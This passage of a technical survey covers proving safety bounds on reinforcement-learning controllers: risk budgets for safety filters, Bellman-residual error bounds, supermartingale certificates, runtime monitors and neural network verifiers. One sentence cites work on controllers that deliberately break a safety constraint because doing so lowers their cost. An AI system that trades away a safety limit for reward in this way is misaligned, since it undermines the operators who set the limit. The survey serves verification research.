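That total can be larger than ε, so the theorem seems to need a stronger condition. Let ε be 0.05, split into two thresholds of 0.025, and suppose that every action in the first state, including the backup policy's, fails with probability 0.04. The filter rejects the agent's proposal, but the backup policy's action is just as risky. In the next state the backup policy has no risk of failure, but the agent proposes an action that fails with probability 0.02, which the filter allows. The overall probability of failure is about 0.059. Subtracting the backup policy's initial risk from ε before splitting it into thresholds would fix the problem.

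Dividing a 5% budget equally over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step, so the courier could never cross, although five crossings would fit within the budget. Goodall and Belardinelli call equal shares overly conservative. For endless runs, they suggest shares that shrink with the square of the step number, which would let the courier cross only on the first step. They also describe a running budget, from which the filter subtracts only the immediate risk of each step, because subtracting the whole future risk would count the same danger repeatedly. They note that tuning the threshold by hand removes the guarantee.

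*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) builds the running budget into the state by adding a "safety level", the failure probability still available from there. With each action the agent also chooses the levels of the possible next states. The average of these levels, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current level, and a failure state always has level 1. The courier starts with 0.05. If it crosses, its level on the far side can be at most (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99, or 0.0404. After five crossings at most 0.001 is left, which is less than the 0.01 needed for a sixth. The paper proves that any memoryless policy on these extended states keeps the total failure probability within the initial level.

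The method requires the true transition probabilities and, for each state, an upper estimate of the lowest achievable risk. Ordinary value iteration approaches the lowest achievable risk from below, so it gives lower estimates instead. Goodall and Belardinelli add that choosing levels as well as actions makes learning harder. *ProSh* (2025) works without a known model, but its budget is an expected discounted cost, so the horizon formula limits what it can guarantee about distant failures.

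An agent may also use all the risk it is allowed. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that break a constraint because doing so lowers their cost. In one simulated environment, runs that broke the constraint had an average cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for runs that kept it. The proposed solution is to optimise only the performance of runs that stay safe.

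A second remedy is to bound the Q-value of the filtered policy itself, which includes the risks the agent will take later. Srinivasan and colleagues train their safety critic this way. Suppose the courier's run lasts 100 steps with no discount. On the last step, crossing has a Q-value of 0.01 and passes. One step earlier, crossing would have a Q-value of 0.0199, because it would include the risk of the last crossing, so the filter blocks it. The courier stays on the pavement until the last step and crosses once. With γ = 0.99 and a much longer run, the filter would allow another crossing about every 460 steps, because discounting reduces the weight of later risks.

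If the critic is exact, Srinivasan and colleagues' lemma keeps the discounted failure probability at or below the threshold. But their analysis assumes that any step that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, which excludes the road and the breaking axle. Goodall and Belardinelli object that this kind of critic may block an action just because the agent would behave badly afterwards, even though a good backup policy could recover.

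The strictest remedy is to ignore probabilities and allow an action only if every possible next state is one from which a fallback controller can keep the system safe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses this rule. Under it, the courier can never cross, and no risk accumulates as long as the model includes everything that can happen. But the rule would also forbid a crossing with a one-in-a-billion risk, and under Gaussian noise, where a disturbance of any size is possible, it may forbid every action. Wang and colleagues therefore constrain the long-term probability of staying safe and restrict how that probability may change from one moment to the next.

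For a courier that crosses whenever the filter lets it, the rules give these results over 100 steps, without discounting:

| Filter rule | Crossings | Chance of being hit |
|---|---|---|
| Backup policy's Q at most 0.01 | 100 | 63% |
| Budget of 5% in equal shares | 0 | 0% |
| Budget of 5% in shrinking shares | 1 | 1% |
| Running budget of 5% | 5 | 4.9% |
| Filtered policy's own Q at most 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
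| No possible outcome may be unsafe | 0 | 0% |

### Expected cost and rare disasters

If Q is an expected cost, Markov's inequality shows how much a bound on the average implies about severe costs. For a total cost C that is never negative,

P(C ≥ c) ≤ E[C] / c

If the expected cost is at most 0.1, the chance of a cost of 100 or more is at most 1 in 1,000. The earlier example, with a cost of 100 once in a thousand runs, reaches that limit exactly, so the average alone can't support a stronger conclusion. Whether 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on what a cost of 100 represents.

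The inequality is also easy to misapply. It uses the cost that the designer assigned, so if a fatal collision has a cost of 1, the same threshold of 0.1 permits a fatal collision in one of every ten runs. It fails when gains can offset losses. A controller that gains 12 in nine runs out of ten and loses 100 in the tenth has an average cost of −0.8, which is below any positive threshold. Discounting weakens the result further. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 100 at step 500 adds only 0.66 to the total, so an expected cost of 0.1 allows it to occur with a probability of 15%, or with certainty if it comes at step 688 or later.

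With a suitable cost, a bound on the average can still limit the chance of failure. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, with no discount. The expected cost is then the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies Boole's inequality, by which the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. So if the expected cost is at most 0.05, the chance of at least one unsafe step is at most 5%. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most earlier work uses approximations or extra assumptions because a limit on the overall chance is hard to handle directly.

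The expected-cost constraint is stricter than the limit on probability that it replaces. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two are not equivalent, even though a well-chosen cost makes the first imply the second. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden zone in 4% of its runs and then stays there for 50 steps, at a cost of 1 per step. It meets a 5% limit on the chance of entering the zone, but its expected cost is 2, forty times the threshold of 0.05.

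## What a bound guarantees when the Q-value is learned

A learned Q̂ can stay below a threshold of 0.05 while its controller crashes on every run, for example if the network outputs 0.01 for every input. Any conclusion about the true Q-value requires a second proof that relates the predictions to what happens next, usually by comparing each step's prediction with the next step's.

### A small Bellman residual

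Putting the network's own predictions into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives the Bellman backup:

(TQ̂)(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[Q̂(s′, π(s′))]

The Bellman residual is the difference e(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − (TQ̂)(s, a). It can be computed from a model of one step, without knowing Q^π. Suppose that its absolute value is at most ε for every state and action. Write D = Q̂ − Q^π for the prediction error. Since Q^π equals its own backup exactly, subtracting the two equations gives

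D(s, a) = e(s, a) + γ E[D(s′, π(s′))]

Let M be the largest absolute value of D. The equation implies M ≤ ε + γM, and therefore

|Q̂ − Q^π| ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

The proof also works for a safety critic, whose backup is 1 in a failure state and γE[Q̂(s′, π(s′))] elsewhere.

Dividing by 1 − γ makes the guarantee much weaker. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the error can be as large as 0.1, so a proof that Q̂ is at most 0.05 shows only that Q^π is at most 0.15. For a safety critic, the earlier formula for a bound that holds at every step then limits the chance of failure within 100 steps to 30% instead of 10%. To keep the error within 0.01, the residual would have to stay below 0.0001 everywhere, or below 0.00001 with γ = 0.999.

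The bound is tight. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that for any system and policy, a value function reaches it if all its predictions are off by the same amount. If Q̂ is 0.1 too low everywhere, both sides of the Bellman equation are too low, the errors nearly cancel, and the residual is only −0.001. Errors that vary randomly from state to state don't cancel like this. So a maximum residual of 0.001 is compatible with a maximum error anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.1.

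Fujimoto and colleagues also found the problem in practice. They trained some networks to minimise the residual directly and others with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly moves predictions towards a fixed copy of the backup. The first group had smaller residuals but larger value errors, even with a million transitions collected by the policy being evaluated.

The residual must also be bounded at every relevant state-action pair, not only those in the dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if a dataset leaves out even one relevant pair, a network can have zero residual on the whole dataset and still be wrong by an arbitrary amount. Suppose a state always leads to a crash, but the data include only the step into the crash, not the crash itself. With γ = 0.99, predictions of 0.0099 before the crash and 0.01 at the crash give zero residual on the data, but the true values are 0.99 and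 1.

Without a discount, ε/(1 − γ) is infinite, but a fixed time limit can still give a finite bound. *CC-AOS* (2026), a paper on deciding when to stop a process, uses a separate value function for each number of remaining steps. It proves that the error is at most the sum of the residuals at those steps if the final values are exact. A residual of 0.001 at each of a hundred steps again gives an error of up to 0.1.

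Proving a residual bound over a continuous set of states is possible, though so far on a small scale. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) proves one for a network that estimates which states a system can reach. In its setting, continuous time with a deadline, the network's error is at most its error at the deadline plus the residual bound times the remaining time. The system was a point whose acceleration is the control input, and the network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons.

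A solver proved an error bound of 0.30 in 23 minutes. It then found a counterexample to 0.27 in 22 seconds. After more training near the counterexample, the solver proved 0.27 in 46 minutes and 0.243 in 92 minutes, but further training couldn't reach the next target, 0.2187. The function that defines the starting region in this example has a minimum of −0.5, so an error of 0.243 is large. Solanki and colleagues report that the solver limits the size of the network in practice.

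### Errors in the safe direction

For a safety claim, only predictions that are too low are dangerous. Suppose that Q̂ is nowhere below its own backup:

Q̂(s, a) ≥ c(s, a) + γ E[Q̂(s′, π(s′))]

The residual e is then never negative, so the error equation gives D(s, a) ≥ γE[D(s′, π(s′))]. Applying this n times shows that D is at least γ^n times its expected value n steps later. If Q̂ and Q^π are bounded, that term shrinks to zero as n grows, so D ≥ 0, which means the network never underestimates the true Q-value. A proof that Q̂ ≤ 0.05 therefore also proves that Q^π ≤ 0.05.

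For a safety critic, the one-sided condition requires Q̂ to be at least 1 in failure states and at least γ times the expected next prediction elsewhere. The network that always outputs 0.01 violates this condition in failure states. The prediction of 0.04 next to the pit in the five-cell corridor also violates it, because the backup there is 0.99. A network that always outputs 1 satisfies the condition but exceeds every threshold below 1. Because the condition rules out predictions that are too low, a network that also stays below the threshold must be reasonably accurate wherever the threshold is close to the true risk.

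A network that narrowly fails can be repaired. If the residual is never below −ε, adding ε/(1 − γ) to every prediction is enough. The left-hand side rises by the full amount and the right-hand side by only γ times as much, which closes the gap of ε. With the earlier numbers this adds 0.1, the same loss as before, but the residual no longer has to be bounded from above because large positive residuals require no correction.

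Training the network to have the margin may take less work. If the training targets add 0.0001 to the cost of each step, an ideal network with γ = 0.99 learns values 0.01 above the true ones. Its residual is 0.0001 everywhere, so fitting errors can reduce the residual by that much before the condition fails.

### Supermartingales and undiscounted risk

The one-sided condition also works without a discount, where it limits the chance of ever failing. The relevant concept is a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value. An example is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games.

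Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use a function B of the state with these properties:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every failure state.
- In every other state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value.

The chance of ever failing from a starting state s₀ is then at most B(s₀). The argument is the same as the earlier one for a Q-value bounded at every step, except that the average can no longer rise. If B stays fixed after a run fails, then for every n, its average after n steps is at most B(s₀) and at least the probability that the run has failed by then.

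We can use a learned Q-value here by setting B(s) = Q̂(s, π(s)). The last two properties are then the safety critic's one-sided condition with γ = 1. If they hold and Q̂ is at most 0.05 at the start, the chance of ever failing is at most 5%, and we don't need a horizon formula to get this bound.

By Ville's inequality, which generalises the argument, the chance that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. This gives a probabilistic version of the formula G(Q̂ ≤ τ). If Q̂ is such a process and starts at 0.001, it stays below 0.05 for the whole run with probability at least 1 − 0.001/0.05 = 0.98.

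Some systems have no useful certificate of this kind. The delivery robot whose axle breaks with probability 0.0001 per step is certain to fail eventually, so B must be at least 1 at the start. Zhi and colleagues instead allow B to rise by up to c per step on average, which limits the chance of failure within T steps to B(s₀) + cT. For the robot, B can be 0 before the axle breaks and 1 afterward, with c = 0.0001. This limits the chance of failure to 1% within 100 steps and 10% within 1,000, compared with 2.0% and 11% from the discounted Q-value.

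Another of their theorems allows the expected value of B to grow by a constant factor at each step. Setting this factor to 1/γ gives the horizon formula with Q̂ in place of the exact Q-value. So if a learned safety critic is never negative and passes the discounted one-sided check, it supports the same claim about failures within H steps as an exact critic with the same value.

A third variant uses k-induction. B may rise by up to c on a single step, as long as it doesn't rise on average over k steps. The limit on the chance of failure becomes kB(s₀) + k(k − 1)c/2. With k = 2, B(s₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the limit is 2.1% instead of 1%, because the values of B at even-numbered steps and at odd-numbered steps form two separate supermartingales, and their risks add.

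B can be a separate network from the controller's Q-network, as it is in Zhi and colleagues' work. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the same general approach. A network learns from sampled steps, and then a solver uses the full model to search for violations, which can be used for further training.

Because there are infinitely many states, Zhi and colleagues check a grid of them and use limits on how quickly the networks and the dynamics can change between grid points. At each grid point outside the failure region, B must fall on average by a margin that depends on the grid spacing. The margin is large enough that B can't rise on average from the states between grid points.

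As written, that requirement seems too strict for an endless run. A nonnegative function can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever, so if B must do so everywhere outside the failure region, the system eventually enters that region, and B(s₀) is at least 1. Adding a constant to B doesn't help, because without a discount it raises both sides equally. The version with a time limit avoids the problem because the allowed rise c leaves room for the margin. For an endless run, one could first prove that the system never leaves a certain safe region after entering it, then require the margin only outside that region.

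### The supporting invariant

A learned function will usually violate these conditions somewhere, for example at joint angles that a robot arm never reaches. A proof can ignore such states if it has a supporting invariant, a set I that contains every initial state and that the system leaves with probability 0. The conditions then need to be checked only inside I. The residual bound and the one-sided discounted condition can also be checked only inside I, provided the check uses the actions the policy picks.

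Without a proof that the system stays in I, the result can be worthless. Suppose that from some state in I the system has a 0.01 probability of leaving I, after which it always crashes, but the network outputs 0 just outside I. The chance of leaving lowers the expected next prediction, so every check inside I passes.

Finding a supporting invariant can be as hard as the original problem. For a worst-case margin, Li and colleagues instead check that the sublevel set of Q is closed in this way.

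### Value functions as certificates

So far the Q-value has been a risk, and the question has been whether a learned estimate happens to satisfy a supermartingale condition. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) instead choose a reward which guarantees that the exact value function of a successful policy gives a certificate, for any formula of linear temporal logic.

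The method first translates the formula into an automaton that runs alongside the system and tracks progress. Success then depends on one or more Streett pairs (A, B), each of which requires that if the run visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often. (B is now a set of states.) The certificate for a pair is a nonnegative function W on a supporting invariant. In states in A but not B, W must fall on average by at least a fixed amount. In states in neither set, W must not rise on average. In B, W may change by any amount. W can't fall forever, so a run can keep returning to A only if it also keeps returning to B, where W can rise again.

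In the simpler of their two reward designs, the policy earns 1 for each step in B, or in a state from which it will never visit A or B again. All other steps earn 0. With V^π the discounted value of this reward and C = 1/(1 − γ) its largest possible value, the certificate is

W = C − V^π

This subtraction also converts reward to cost, so W is the expected discounted number of steps spent outside the rewarded states. As the system gets closer to the reward, discounting reduces the value less, so V^π rises and W falls. Besides the reward, the theorem requires a supporting invariant, a policy that reaches a rewarded state with probability 1 from every state in that invariant, and a common upper limit on the expected time to do so from states in A but not B.

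This design usually requires knowing where the policy can end up staying permanently, which Abate and colleagues call generally unrealistic. That knowledge isn't needed for a formula such as "visit b again and again", where the rewarded states are just those labelled b.

Their alternative design requires only the specification. It gives a reward r_B in B and a penalty r_A in states that are in A but not B, and discounts only at those two kinds of state. Again W = C − V^π, but now C = r_B/(1 − γ). The supporting invariant is still necessary, and the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B must be at most some constant H. The reward must also be large enough relative to the penalty:

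r_B / r_A ≥ (γ^−(H+1) − 1) / (1 − γ)

The worked example has a single variable x that starts at 100. At each step the controller halves x, and noise adds a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. The specification requires x to stay at or above −1 until it settles for good between −1 and 1. The supporting invariant is −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 100 before settling and −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 afterwards.

x takes seven steps to fall from 100 to below 1. With the simpler design and γ = 0.99, C is 100 and V^π is 100 × 0.99⁷, or 93.2, so W starts at 6.8. W is 5.9 one step later and reaches 0 when x settles. For the alternative design, when H = 7, the reward must be at least 8.4 times the penalty, so a reward of 10 and a penalty of 1 are enough.

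The experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with walls, holes and five labelled zones. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6, while staying put always works. For each of eight specifications, Abate and colleagues took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. They computed the value functions exactly by solving a system of linear equations, then checked the certificate conditions in every state of the invariant. As an independent comparison, they used PRISM to compute the probability that each policy satisfies its specification.

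| Specification | Probability of success for the non-satisfying policy |
|---|---|
| Reach b | 0.176 |
| Reach b and never enter a hole | 0.453 |
| Eventually stay in e for good, and never enter a hole | 0.105 |
| Visit b again and again | 0.217 |
| Visit a and b again and again, and never enter a hole | 0.833 |
| If visits to a or b never end, visits to e do | 0.021 |
| Reach c, then d, then visit a and b again and again, and never enter a hole | 0.077 |
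| If visits to a never end, neither do visits to b or c | 0.074 |

For every satisfying policy the certificates were valid and PRISM gave a probability of 1. For every non-satisfying policy the check failed.

These certificates prove that a policy succeeds with probability 1, but they can't prove a numerical risk threshold. The policy that succeeds with probability 0.833 has no valid certificate, and the failed check doesn't show whether its risk is 17% or 90%.

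For a plain "always" formula, the method also adds little. A violation of G(Q̂ ≤ τ) puts the automaton in a state that it never leaves. That state belongs to A, and B is empty, so W would have to keep falling there forever, which is impossible. The supporting invariant therefore can't contain any violations. Since the system never leaves the invariant, the invariant alone proves G(Q̂ ≤ τ), and a constant W satisfies the remaining conditions. The value function contributes to the proof only when the formula also includes a goal, as all eight specifications in the experiment do.

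The theorems cover continuous state spaces but assume exact values, which were available in the experiment. Abate and colleagues left neural approximation in continuous spaces for future work, and no follow-up seems to have attempted it. They point out that the certificate is valid if the conditions hold, however W was obtained, so an approximate value function could qualify.

How much error the condition could tolerate depends on its slack. If the expected time to reach a rewarded state is up to 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the theorem for the simpler design guarantees only that W falls by an average of 0.0037 per step. Errors in W at the start and end of a step can together cancel that fall unless each is below about 0.002, which is a tight limit when W can be as large as 100. Where the system has settled for good, W is exactly 0 and there is no slack, so a slightly uneven network output would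 violate the condition somewhere. Rounding small outputs down to 0 might fix this.

### Certificates with a probability

Other certificates give a numerical lower bound on the probability that the system satisfies its specification. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, replace the supporting invariant with a stochastic invariant, a set I that the system may leave with limited probability. They use a nonnegative function V₀ that is at least 1 outside I and doesn't rise on average inside it. The chance of ever leaving I is then at most the starting value of V₀, by the same argument as for failure states. If a second certificate shows that runs that stay in I satisfy the specification with probability 1, the system satisfies it with probability at least 1 minus the starting value of V₀. The theorem applies to specifications that don't depend on any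 finite initial part of the run.

In their example, a gambler starts with 10 coins, wins one with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49 at each step, and stops at 0. The true probability of reaching 0 is about 0.670. Let I be all amounts below 50. Then V₀, the probability of reaching 50 before 0, is 0.38. Inside I, the distance to 50 falls by 0.02 per step on average, which proves that a gambler who never reaches 50 must end up at 0. The certified lower bound is therefore 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A high enough cut-off brings this bound as close to 0.670 as desired.

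*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of automaton. Both groups use a solver to find polynomial certificates automatically. Henzinger and colleagues require the dynamics and the controller to be polynomial as well, and they tested the method on random walks. This setting is still far from a neural controller with a neural Q-value.

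A failed search for a certificate could mean that the specification is false, that the search was too narrow, or that the proof rule is too weak. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) rules out the third explanation for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If such a system satisfies a linear temporal logic formula with probability 1, a certificate of the paper's type exists. If it satisfies the formula with a lower probability, certificates exist for bounds as close to that probability as desired. The result doesn't extend to continuous states, and it doesn't guarantee that a network of a given size can represent the certificate.

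For the requirement that the chance of ever failing is at most 5%, it is enough to let I be all non-failure states, without any of these additions. V₀ is then the earlier function B.

### When the model is wrong

All of these conditions involve an expected next value, computed from a model of the system. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, Q̂ may fall below its true backup even though the proof was correct. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests the condition during operation. The condition concerns only the average, so a single rise in the certificate doesn't prove a violation. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets.

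The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it bets part of its wealth that the certificate will rise by more than the condition allows on average. If the condition holds, no betting strategy can make a profit on average, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, then by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, however long it runs.

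One of their examples is a robot that moves 0.01 towards a target or slips back by the same distance. The certificate is the distance to the target. On level ground the robot slips a quarter of the time, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. A forward step scores −1/4 and a slip scores 3/4, which average to 0. On an unmodelled slope the robot slips more often, so the average score becomes positive, and if the monitor bets well, its wealth tends to grow.

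The method could also monitor a discounted Q-value. Before failure, the one-sided condition for a safety critic allows Q̂ to rise by at most Q̂(1 − γ)/γ per step on average. The monitor can use this limit even though it depends on the state.

Detection can be slow or fail. In a simulated building that lost 8% of its heating, a monitor that gave more weight to past observations from similar states raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. Monitors that weighted all observations equally or favoured recent ones never raised one. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened another controller's input by 5%, the condition was false at every step, but each monitor detected this in fewer than half of the runs. At 20%, every monitor detected it in every run, after a median of between 1,349 and 2,264 observations. A robot that makes 50 observations a second would take 27 to 45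 seconds to collect that many, and it could crash well before then.

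## Proofs about the network's output alone

The simplest approach is to prove that Q̂ is at most τ for every input in a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each input variable. This is an open-loop property, so the proof needs only the network's weights, not a model of the controlled system. Marzari and colleagues call such step-wise checks the most mature class of verification tools for reinforcement learning.

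### Bounding a two-neuron network

Suppose a vehicle drives through a tunnel, and x is its distance in metres to the right of the centre line, from −1 at the left wall to 1 at the right. A tiny network predicts the risk of hitting a wall:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

Q̂ = 0.1 + 0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂

The function max(0, z), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The true maximum of Q̂ is 0.7, at either wall. Let the threshold be 0.8.

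Interval bound propagation computes limits for each neuron from the limits on the previous layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so Q̂ is at most 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.3. This bound is above 0.8, so the check is inconclusive. The bound is too high because it includes the case where both neurons equal 1, which is impossible because the vehicle would have to be at both walls at once.

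Linear bounds keep each neuron's dependence on x. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line joining its values at the two ends. Similarly, h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when we add these bounds, leaving 1, so Q̂ is at most 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. In larger networks, the bound on Q̂ is usually somewhat above its true maximum.

Branch and bound removes slack by splitting the problem. If we cut the box at x = 0, then in the right half h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so even the interval method gives 0.7. The left half gives the same, which proves the bound. With a threshold of 0.65, neither half would pass, and testing x = 1 would give a counterexample. For networks with many inputs, cutting the box creates too many pieces, so verifiers split on the sign of a neuron's input instead. Within each case, that neuron is linear.

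Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools in this yearly contest have converged on linear bounds with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

### Exact encodings

Another approach is to hand the whole network to a solver as a set of constraints and ask for an input with Q̂ above 0.8. The sums are easy to express, but the ReLUs aren't linear. A mixed-integer program describes each ReLU y = max(0, z) with a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 and a constant M at least as large as any size z can take:

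y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M(1 − b), y ≤ Mb

Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and setting b = 0 forces y = 0. In the tunnel, the two neurons give four combinations of b values. Two of them cover the right and left halves, where the maximum Q̂ is 0.7, and the other two allow only x = 0, where Q̂ is 0.1. Q̂ never exceeds 0.8, so the bound holds. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations, but a good solver rules out most of them in groups.

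A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes the same problem written as a logical formula, in which each ReLU becomes "if z ≥ 0 then y = z, else y = 0". The solver combines a search over true and false cases with a procedure for linear inequalities.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to put off most of the case splits. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear inequalities. It gives every quantity a tentative value, lets some values break the rules for a while, and repairs them one at a time. In their example the output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the question is whether an x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All values start at 0, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

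1. It raises the output to 0.5, which no longer equals the sum of the two neurons.
2. It raises the first neuron's output to 0.5, which no longer fits that neuron's input of 0.
3. It raises the neuron's input to 0.5, which no longer equals x.
4. It raises x to 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as it should.

All the rules now hold, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and the algorithm found it without splitting into cases. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm split on a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times.

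Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight questions about networks with 300 ReLUs. Each question was whether some output could reach a given constant, which is the same form as a check against a Q-value threshold. With a limit of four hours per question, Reluplex answered all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi answered three. Of the four SMT solvers, two answered two questions each and two answered none. In all eight cases, some input did make the output reach the constant, so the test measured how well the solvers find violations, not how quickly they prove that none exist.

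### Why no fast method is known

Checking a threshold is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues argue this by turning a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem has n clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true, and it computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ it computes

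1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if any part is true and 0 if all three are false. The sum over all clauses is n when every clause is satisfied.

Fractional inputs can also give a sum of n, for example when every variable is 0.5, even if the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues add a component meant to rule out such inputs, but as printed it does not exclude 0.5. The penalty x − max(0, 2x − 1) works instead, because it is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the network subtracts 3n times this penalty for each variable, its output reaches n when the formula has a solution and never exceeds n − 1 when it has none. Proving that Q̂ is at most n − 1 over the whole box then amounts to proving that the formula has no solution.

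A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, and no method is known that does this. The result applies only to the worst case. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks built in a similar way from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and in 2025 three tools solved all 100 of its problems.

### What size of network verifiers can handle

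The tool α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with branch and bound, won the 2025 competition. These are some of its results:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
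| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Image classifier, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The tool had no trouble with the largest network but failed in more than a third of cases on a transformer about 1,800 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and the width of the input box. Some of the VGG16 problems, for example, change only a single pixel of one image. Several benchmarks also exclude problems that simple methods could already solve, so the success rates are a poor estimate of performance on an average problem.

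A bound on Q̂ is useful only if its box covers all the states the controller may encounter, so the box must be wide. The problems in the table's second row come closest to this case because they cover a whole bounded state space. Their networks also include the system's dynamics, which are needed to prove that the system never leaves a sublevel set. These networks are tiny, but the problems were harder for the other tools. NeuralSAT solved 10 of the 12, PyRAT 8, and NNV 3.

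For a controller whose input is a camera image, a box containing all possible images would consist mostly of noise. One way to avoid this is to attach a second network that generates images. In a benchmark based on steering an aircraft along a taxiway, the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the scene. Six of seven tools solved all 60 problems, each covering a small region of these inputs. Such a proof applies only to images that the generator can produce.

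*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) again ranks α,β-CROWN first, and the largest network is still VGG16. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second among the 13 tools.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier that is sound in theory can still report a false proof, because computers round numbers and programs have bugs. Katz and colleagues chose rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 0.000001. They state that this check increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness.

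Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but exposing a false proof is harder because it requires finding a counterexample that the tool missed. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team therefore built 50 problems with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. CORA wrongly reported 18 of the 50 as proved, and NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12. The team's own tool found all 50 counterexamples.

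The CIFAR-100 results from the same year contradict each other. NNV got credit for proving 190 of 200 properties and α,β-CROWN for refuting 29, so at least 19 properties were counted as both proved and refuted. This is probably because NNV has a statistical method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The main scoring penalised neither tool. When the organisers rescored the results with a tolerance of 0.000001, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong.

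They tried a tolerance because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, and some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. But a tolerance also changes the property being checked. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool can prove the original property while another correctly refutes the loosened one. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it violates the exact property when run on a fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns points but doesn't overturn the proof. Borderline cases still depend on the details of the reference software.

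For a Q-value, one precaution is to leave a margin, such as proving that Q̂ is at most 0.0499 when the threshold is 0.05, but this doesn't help with very small thresholds. Under the horizon formula, limiting failures to 1% over 1,000 steps requires a threshold of about 0.0000004, which is below both tolerances.

Some tools handle rounding more carefully than others. PyRAT's developers, for example, say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017 that every tool should output a proof that others can check, and Kaulen and colleagues call this a long-term goal. Users would then have to trust only the small program that checks the proof.

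### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process and computed a table that scores each possible piece of advice. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 networks to approximate it in under 3 megabytes.

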